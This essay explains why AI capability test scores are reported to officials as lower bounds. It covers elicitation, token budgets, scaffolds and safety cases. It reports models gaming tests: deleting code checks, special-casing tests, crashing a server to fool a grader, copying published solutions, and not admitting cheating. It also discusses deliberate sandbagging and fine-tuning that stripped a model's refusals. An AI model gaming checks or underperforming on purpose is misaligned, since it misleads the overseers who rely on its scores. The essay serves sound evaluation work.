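# Reporting AI capability test scores to officials as lower bounds

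## Why a test score can understate what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do in ordinary use. AI companies and government institutes run these tests before and after a model's release, often to find out whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Suppose an official reads in a test report that a model "solved 30% of the tasks" and has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

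The 30% score came from one way of running the test. With a better prompt or a larger computing budget, the same model might have solved half the tasks. Evaluators therefore often call a score a lower bound, meaning that the true quantity is at least that large. Whether this is justified depends on which quantity they mean and how the tests work.

### What the score belongs to

A tester starts with a particular version of a model and a set of tasks, then writes a prompt containing instructions for the model. If the tasks involve more than answering questions, the tester also gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use the tools, keep notes, plan and retry. The tester decides how many attempts to allow and sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on each task (a token is a word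 or a piece of one) and, in effect, how much computing it can use. Finally, a grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, marks the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, calls all of these choices together the "evaluation protocol" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It warns that testing a model with a badly suited prompt shows little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

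In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The models had a command line and Python. Each run could use up to 10 million tokens, ten times the usual budget for that test, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. A program checked the answers, and a run counted as a success if any one of them was right. When the researchers instead counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks, even though the models had done exactly the same work.

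A score of "30% of the tasks" is ambiguous unless the reader knows how the grader combined the attempts. If the grader averaged them, a model that solves the same three tasks in ten every time scores 30%, and so does a model that solves every task on three tries out of ten. The second model is much more useful to a patient attacker, who can retry any task until it succeeds.

So the score measures the whole test set-up, and the model is only one part of that. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its elicitation details is a claim about a testing configuration. They audited thousands of academic papers that test language models and found these details missing more often than not. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About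 half of the abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general.

### How the same model can do better later

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a test. It doesn't require training a new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes most of the usual methods. The others are fine-tuning and larger budgets.

- Testers can rewrite the prompt, for instance to ask for a plan first or to break a long task into steps.
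- They can add tools. A model with a Python interpreter can run a calculation that it would otherwise have to produce as text, with more chance of error.
- They can improve the scaffold, so that the model checks its work, or so that several copies of it criticise each other's answers.
- They can allow repeated attempts and keep the best one. In hacking this is often the realistic measure, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked.
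- They can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. This can add skill, and it can also remove the model's habit of refusing certain requests.
- They can spend more computing on each task through a larger token budget or longer reasoning.

A test score can badly understate a model's knowledge if the model refuses to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) OpenAI published for anyone to download. The released version scored zero on one biology test because it declined to answer. The researchers then trained it further, with rewards for complying and with added biology material, and it scored above the human expert baseline.

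The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what the same model could score with better elicitation. Nobody knows its size at the time of the test, though later tests sometimes reveal part of it.

### Successes and failures carry different weight

If a model breaks into a test server, then it can break into that server with that set-up. But a success can be false. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has caught models searching the internet for the answers. If the successes are real, the score is a lower bound. Let S be the score in the testers' set-up, and C the highest score the model could reach on the same tasks in any set-up that anyone might build. The testers' set-up is one of those, so S ≤ C. No test result gives an upper limit on C.

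A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because either the model or the tester may be responsible. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, sorts failures in its elicitation guidelines by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. METR tells evaluators to fix these failures or count the run as a success. Other failures look real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept and there is no obvious fix. Some cases fall in between. If an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, working faster would help it on that task but hurt it on another.

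The label "real" is provisional. METR acknowledges that such a failure may come from tools that would take a lot of labour to design, and it describes its whole scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested experimentally.

A low score does not always mean that the tester set too small a token budget. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained about 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but its success rate barely moved when the testers simulated much larger budgets. The model seems to have been using tokens without making progress.

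Even then, the result rules out only one remedy. McFadyen and colleagues say that the weak gains are specific to their protocol and might not hold with a different scaffold or a different way of using the compute. Their own HealthBench results support this. When they converted the scores into passes and fails, letting a model submit more than one answer raised the pass rate by about 14 points, even though extra tokens had done almost nothing on the same benchmark.

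How much should a failure count, then? Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), from an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, holds that absence of evidence is not strict evidence of absence, and adds in a footnote that it is still some evidence. A little arithmetic shows how much. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d the probability that this test would have brought the ability out if it were there. Assume that a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

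p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a model is as likely as not to have an ability (p = 50%), and the test would detect that ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%. If the test would detect it only three times in ten, the probability is still 41% after a failure, and the official has learned little. But the detection rate, d, is unknown. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried", which is what d measures.

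### The case against upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) bases a policy argument on this asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

1. When a model completes a task, this establishes that it has the ability. The abilities it has demonstrated form a lower bound.
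2. The bound is firm only for tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. Real attacks don't come from a standard set, and performance there may be a good deal higher.
3. When a model fails, the ability may still be there. No principled method can tell testers that their elicitation was the best possible, and later fine-tuning, scaffolds or ways of using the model may turn failures into successes.
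4. The missing piece may also arrive during use. A model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task could pick up the rest from material in its prompt.
5. Evaluations can therefore establish lower bounds on capability and cannot establish upper bounds.
6. Security measures must at minimum guard against what the model has demonstrated. They must also go further, and nobody can be certain how much further.

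Their main evidence for the third step is a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, one class of flaw, in the original set-up. When Project Naptime put it in a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

That example proves that the first set-up was poor, not that a careful team would miss as much. The flat HealthBench curve suggests that on some tests extra computing, at least, would add little to the score. But a team that can't tell when its elicitation is complete can't know whether its own test resembles HealthBench or the first attempt at buffer overflows, so the argument doesn't really depend on the size of the jump.

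Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The case relied on tests to show that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), experience in other safety-critical industries suggests that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't on their own support a high-stakes decision to deploy. The safety case used the model's behaviour on particular tasks to support a claim about what it lacked internally.

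### When a ceiling may be defensible

An official worried about misuse may not need to know C, the best result anyone could ever get from the model. It may be enough to know A, the best result a particular kind of attacker could get. If the testers are at least as good at elicitation as the attacker, and their tasks represent the attack well, then A ≤ S, where S is the test score. The score is then both a lower bound on C and an upper bound on A. Barnett and Thiergart concede a version of this point.

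*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example for hacking. It starts by specifying an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then defends the fairly modest claim that the model does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the real job, estimate how people at each level perform without the model, and use those estimates to set the pass mark. The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an amateur, but for a sophisticated group, testers should keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns.

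Other sources add conditions. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the model fail the stand-in tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that it stay incapable through any changes it undergoes while in use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) requires testers either to get close to the model's ceiling or to know how to extrapolate to it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, asks signatories to be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant misuse actors. Barnett and Thiergart want testers to be better than the attackers. That standard seems safer, because a team that only matches the attackers has no room for a mistake.

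Wallace and colleagues did something close to this for gpt-oss. Their assumed attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own best training methods. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

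This is about as clear as a ceiling claim gets, because a reader can see whom it covers. It doesn't cover a government with ten times the budget, and it probably doesn't cover someone who downloads the same weights in a few years and applies better training methods. Goemans and colleagues raise the related problem that nation states may hold private collections of software vulnerabilities that no tester can train on. If a company keeps its weights secret, testers can have advantages over outsiders, such as fine-tuning access, but the claim then depends on nobody stealing the weights. The reply also works only for human misuse. If the concern is a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, there is no outsider with limited resources for testers to outperform, and the model might use abilities they never found.

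The official who was given the 30% score therefore has three questions. How much higher could the same model score, and who could get that score from it? Is 30% really a lower bound, or could it be too high? What should the government do now, given that the score may rise?

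## Estimating how much higher the score could go

Telling an official that a 30% score "could be higher" doesn't help much without an estimate of how much higher. The decision about safeguards probably stays the same if better elicitation would raise the score to 32%, but it may well change if the score would reach 80%. Testers can't measure the whole elicitation gap, but they can measure how much the score rises when they work harder, project how much more it would rise with further work of the same kind, and list the methods they didn't try.

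### The procedure

METR's elicitation guidelines and the protocol of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contain most of these steps.

1. Split the tasks into a development set and a test set. Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on the development tasks, and keep the test tasks for the final run.
2. Run a simple set-up first as a baseline. Without one, nobody can tell later how much the extra work achieved.
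3. Read the failed runs, and separate the spurious failures, which have an easy fix, from those that look real.
4. Change one element of the set-up at a time.
5. Run the model with a large token budget and plot the score against the tokens used.
6. Fine-tune the model, if the developer allows it.
7. Report what worked, what didn't and what nobody tried.

Testers need the separate development set because a prompt tuned on the test tasks may work only on those tasks. METR tells them to deal with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure before stopping. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. On the test tasks, they may still fix spurious failures but not real ones.

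METR allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. This is quicker than fixing the run and repeating it, but the score then includes tasks the model never finished. Because that score estimates what the model would have done, the report should also give the raw score.

Testers can look for signs of weak elicitation. Success rates should fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest, and if a model fails many easy tasks, something is probably wrong with the set-up. If it does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the testers have probably tuned the set-up too closely to the development tasks. They can also try the whole procedure on an older model whose abilities they know.

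AISI's researchers report negative results too, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. These results would also help an official judge how much higher a score could go. If ten sensible changes to the prompt each moved the score by a point or less, an eleventh is unlikely to double it. But this isn't evidence about other kinds of methods, such as fine-tuning.

### Changing one thing at a time

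Project Naptime changed several things about the test at once. The original account by Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, lets readers see which changes mattered. They started from CyberSecEval 2, a Meta test in which a model saw a program's source code and had to give one input that would break it. The model couldn't write out its reasoning or run code. Glazunov and Brand let models write out their reasoning and gave them a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check of each attempt.

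Barnett and Thiergart describe GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows as the share of flaws the model exploited. In the original source, they are average scores on a test that gives partial credit. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt, every success earned only partial credit, even with 20 attempts, so that prompt may never have produced a complete exploit.

The same tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score with one attempt rose from 0.02 to 0.04. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain so many tools together. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 after they added a sentence to the prompt telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

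The second type of task in the experiment, advanced memory corruption, shows why testers should measure the effect of each change separately. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution from some of these tasks. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.12 with the original prompt and 0.32 with Naptime, both on a single attempt. When Glazunov and Brand ran the original prompt with only a more reliable crash detector added, the score was 0.26. Better crash detection therefore accounted for 0.14 of the 0.20 gain, and the new tools and room to reason added only about 0.06.

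Some recent models' scores still depend on the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder questions and by 3 on the easier ones. For GPT-5.5, the differences were 6 and 4 points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model depended on the scaffold most, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend on it less.

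Even this experiment, which Starace registered in advance, did not completely isolate the scaffold's effect. The simplest scaffold came with a different web-browsing tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software defect. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) did not find the advantage many people expected from scaffolds that developers build for their own models. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's usual generic scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the generic scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat it for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR's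 versions of the two products were still rough, and both products normally have a human user who checks in on the work. Even so, an evaluator would have had no basis for adding ten points to METR's results to allow for better scaffolds.

### The score as a curve

Testers can raise a token budget gradually and measure how the score changes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) argues that testers should therefore report capability as a curve of performance against compute. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the model would score with more compute.

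AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private hacking test suites on models from November 2025 and earlier. They allowed much larger budgets than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI also let the models summarize their earlier work so that long runs would fit in their working memory. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. The newer models gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones did.

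Long runs are fairly cheap. At AISI's limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the average price, a tester could run 71 hacking tasks five times each for about $3,550. Attackers with modest means can therefore also afford to use a capability that appears only at 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper gives the technical detail behind AISI's argument, compared the usual budget on five public benchmarks with a larger one.

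| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Still rising at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
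| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible because the larger budget was only about a third above the usual one. Every model was still improving when the test ended. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million on the two software benchmarks, performance rose by about 25%. Anyone reporting that more computing adds little needs to give both budgets.

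To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. Let y(B) be the score with a budget of B tokens, and let M be the largest budget tested. The slope at the end is

g = (y(M) − y(M/2)) / log₁₀(2),

which is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve passes as flat if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

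This test is strict, and on a small set of tasks a few runs can change its result. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is one or two runs out of 500. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, with five runs each, a single run is worth 1.7 points. Testers should therefore give error bars for the slope as well as for the score. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

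By this measure, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. AISI had reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

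### Projecting beyond the last budget

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate on its hacking tasks, which allows a rough projection. Suppose the model with the 30% score had 26% at 5 million tokens and reached 30% at 10 million. If each further doubling also adds four points, it will reach 34% at 20 million, 38% at 40 million and 42% at 80 million.

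"About 42% at eight times the budget, if the trend holds" is more useful to an official than "could be higher". But the trend may not hold, because the straight line describes an average over hacking tasks within the budgets AISI tested, and it must eventually bend, since no score can pass 100%. AISI lists estimating the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones as an open question. Projecting one or two more doublings of the budget seems reasonable to me only where the testers can show that several earlier doublings fit the same line.

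Task length also helps in estimating how much a larger token budget could raise the score. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose almost in proportion to human time, with each doubling of task length multiplying the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. An agent needed thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If testers allow only 2 million tokens for a task of that length, a failure is almost no evidence that the model can't do it.

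A flat curve can also mislead, because models sometimes stop before using their full budget. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr points out that PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a small model, but several stop after two to four. Raising the limit to 20 hours would not change their scores, but a scaffold that made them continue might.

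The gain also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned after each answer whether it was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Testers should pick the condition that matches the use they worry about. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks whether they worked.

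More tokens can even lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of two mid-sized open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in which accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. The curves of McFadyen and colleagues can't show such a drop because they credit each run with its best answer so far. Testers who score only the final answer should report the best budget, which may not be the largest.

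### Why AISI caps its time-horizon tests

AISI also publishes results from a token budget it knows is too small. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task. On that budget, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with that success rate.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for the cap. The cap keeps conditions the same for old and new models, so AISI can compare them over time. It also keeps the test hard enough to measure a model's time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt without it. When a model solves every task, its time horizon could be almost any length beyond the longest task.

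The lower bound can be a large understatement. At 50 million tokens, AISI's estimate for the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure should be treated with some caution because AISI had earlier said its longest task was 12 hours, so the estimate depends partly on a fitted curve. The estimate for another recent model rose by a similar ratio, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and both figures are within the range of task lengths.

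The cap also makes the comparison over time somewhat less reliable. Under the cap, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. The capped series is useful for checking whether this year's models beat last year's under equal conditions, but an official who wants to know what a determined attacker could do with the model needs the 50-million-token figure.

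### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of its tries. If the tries are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. At least one try therefore succeeds 89% of the time. In general, if p is the success rate per try and k the number of tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The jump from 20% to 89% helps only someone who can recognise the successful attempt, as a hacker usually can. A person with ten different answers to a chemistry question, one or two of them right, may do no better than with a single answer. If they pick at random, their chance of being right is 20% again. Models also have difficulty checking their own work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten leading models, identifies the difficulty of choosing a correct answer after producing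 it as a basic limit on what repeated attempts can achieve.

The formula applies to a single task, but test reports usually give an average over many. If a model always solves one fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 20% and stays at 20% after ten tries. If it solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is also 20%, but ten tries raise it to about 50%. Ten independent tries can raise an average of 20% to at most 89%, and only if every task is equally hard for the model.

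Naptime's memory-corruption tasks show how large the error can be. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with one attempt, and the formula would predict 0.98 with ten, but the measured score was 0.51. Testers should therefore run each task several times, apply the formula to each task separately, and then average the results. If a task has no successes in five or ten runs, they still won't know whether its success rate is zero or just small.

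Ten tries normally cost ten times as much as one, but McFadyen and colleagues kept the total budget the same when they compared one long run with ten short ones. They counted the ten short runs as a success if any of them passed. With ten short runs, the share of HealthBench tasks passed rose from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had added almost nothing there. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the gain was under three points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, so hard mathematics seems to need longer runs. An evaluator with a fixed budget should try both approaches before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

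### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

A 2024 METR study compared how much a developer's training and an outside team's adjustments each improved performance. METR built agents on several versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and question answering. With the same basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version on 30%. Using unrounded scores, METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

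METR then tried to improve on the June version with better tools and prompts. It also added a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, which chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose another 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically better once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work.

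The study may understate the gap, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and left out obvious methods such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not especially dangerous. A developer trains its model to program well but has little reason to train it to attack power stations, so there may be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks like that. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger than it was.

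Testers can study fine-tuning more directly by hiding a model's ability and trying to recover it. They train the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because they know what the model can do with the password, they can see which methods recover that ability without it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability. Where no demonstrations existed but someone could judge the answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often worked too, though less reliably.

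*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to find by adapting circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the abilities, but activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken model could do. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the necessary access.

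If an outside evaluator couldn't fine-tune the model, a long list of failed prompts is weak evidence that the model can't score higher on programming or hacking, because prompting is the method that failed in the experiment. It is somewhat better evidence for multiple-choice knowledge tests.

All the steps so far depend on the model trying. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, could produce a flat curve at any token budget. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to train five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team to identify those two. After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal signals, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. When it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

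The testers recovered the models' abilities more easily than they detected the deception. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so the testers couldn't use it to identify which models were sandbagging. This hardly matters for estimating the elicitation gap, which includes any increase in score, whatever the reason the earlier score was lower.

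But the example had to come from the same kind of task; training on other tasks, where the models weren't hiding anything, did not work. Barnett and Thiergart raise the harder case of an ability that no human has, such as finding a type of software flaw that nobody knows about, where testers have no correct answer to train the model on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may be easier to draw out the full ability of a model with an artificial lock than of one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

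### Why there is no standard multiplier

There is no simple rule for estimating how much higher a test score could go, such as adding 50% to it. The closest figure is in AISI's elicitation protocol, which compares the gains from elicitation to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. The figure seems to come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

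Davidson and colleagues compared improvements on tests with different scales by asking how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same result without the improvement. If a model trained with an amount C of computing performs as well with the improvement as an ordinary model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Toolformer, for instance, was a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20.

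Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues examined were above 5 and some were above 20, so 20 was not an upper limit. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. The researchers took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in the individual estimates. They also didn't know how far the gains would add up when someone combined several methods.

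Even an exact compute-equivalent gain would not tell an official how many points to add to a 30% score. A gain of 5 improves performance as much as five times the training compute would, so converting it into points requires knowing how scores on that particular test rise with training compute. Evaluators of a new hacking test rarely know this. Eli and Joel, who worked with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the 2023 estimates into a forecast of how such gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed.

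The experiments since then suggest that no single multiplier fits every model and test. Changing the scaffold changed Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6 on the same questions. A larger token budget multiplied the time horizons AISI measured by about seven, but when METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its software time horizon barely changed. A multiplier large enough to cover the gains from Naptime on the hacking tests would have been far too large for HealthBench.

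Some patterns help with a first guess. Gaps tend to be large when the original set-up lacked basic tools, when the tasks are long compared with the token budget, and when the model can check its own work. They tend to be smaller when a competent team has already tuned the set-up and the curve has been flat over several doublings. These patterns suggest where to look harder, but a company that bases a safety margin on them should still measure the gap for its own model and test.

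The estimate then includes a record of what nobody tried. An official who reads "We did not fine-tune the model, and no run exceeded 10 million tokens" can see where a higher score is most likely to come from. METR suggests checking the estimate later, either by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the evaluators' projection with what people eventually got the model to do. Evaluators who have done this for several models can report how far their earlier estimates fell short, which is better evidence about their next estimate than a multiplier from someone else's test.

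## Checking that the score really is a lower bound

Every estimate of how much higher a score could go starts from the measured score. If a model scored 30% but earned 10 of those points by copying answers from the internet, an official who adds a margin to 30% starts 10 points too high. Testers therefore need to look for errors that inflate a score before they report it as a lower bound.

### One score, three quantities

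Suppose the 30% score comes from 100 hacking tasks. People use a number like this to make three different claims.

- **Success on these items.** The model passed 30 of these 100 tasks in this set-up.
- **Ability at this kind of task.** The model would also solve about 30% of similar tasks that it has never seen.
- **Effect in the world.** With the model's help, attackers would break into networks that they couldn't have broken into before.

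If the grading is right, 30% is a lower bound on what the model could score on these 100 tasks. But if the model had memorised some of the solutions, 30% overstates its ability. The score also doesn't measure the model's effect, because nobody can convert a percentage of test tasks into a number of successful attacks without further evidence.

### Leaked test material

A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may find them during the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes ExploitBench, a test containing 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

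OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated this result, because the flaws are old enough to have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different, later one and used it to run its own code on the target, which earns full marks.

Remembering old flaws helps someone attack computers whose owners haven't installed updates, so the 100% score is still evidence about that threat. It is poor evidence about attacks that use unpublished flaws. To measure that threat, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. In that version, Astra took control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. An official who wants to know about new flaws should rely on the second test and ignore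 the 100%.

The test environment can also leak information. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the instructions left out how many to look for. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out the number from the name of a setting in the environment, which included the phrase "single_true". If credit requires naming the exact set, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. With the clue that there is only one binder, a guess is right 20% of the time, which is most of the way to OpenAI's 30% threshold. The released model scored 0%, so the clue did not inflate its result. But a 20% score from one of the earlier versions could have come from reading the setting's name and guessing.

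Models with internet access can look answers up. CAISI searched its old test records and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking-competition task by finding a published solution, and one in which o3 did the same. On another test, o3 downloaded newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair and read how someone else had fixed the problem.

Copied answers can raise a score substantially. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's change history. Counting those as failures would lower the score to about 61%.

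### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

A grader usually checks for some sign of success, and a model may produce that sign without doing the task. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down. On 5 of 498 software tasks, o4-mini passed by removing existing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests, which inflated its score by one percentage point. CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though its search tool may have missed some cases.

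Attempts to cheat are much more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no cheating that got past this check. Asking the models can't replace reading the transcripts, because they did not reliably admit what they had done, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left no trace of it in their written reasoning.

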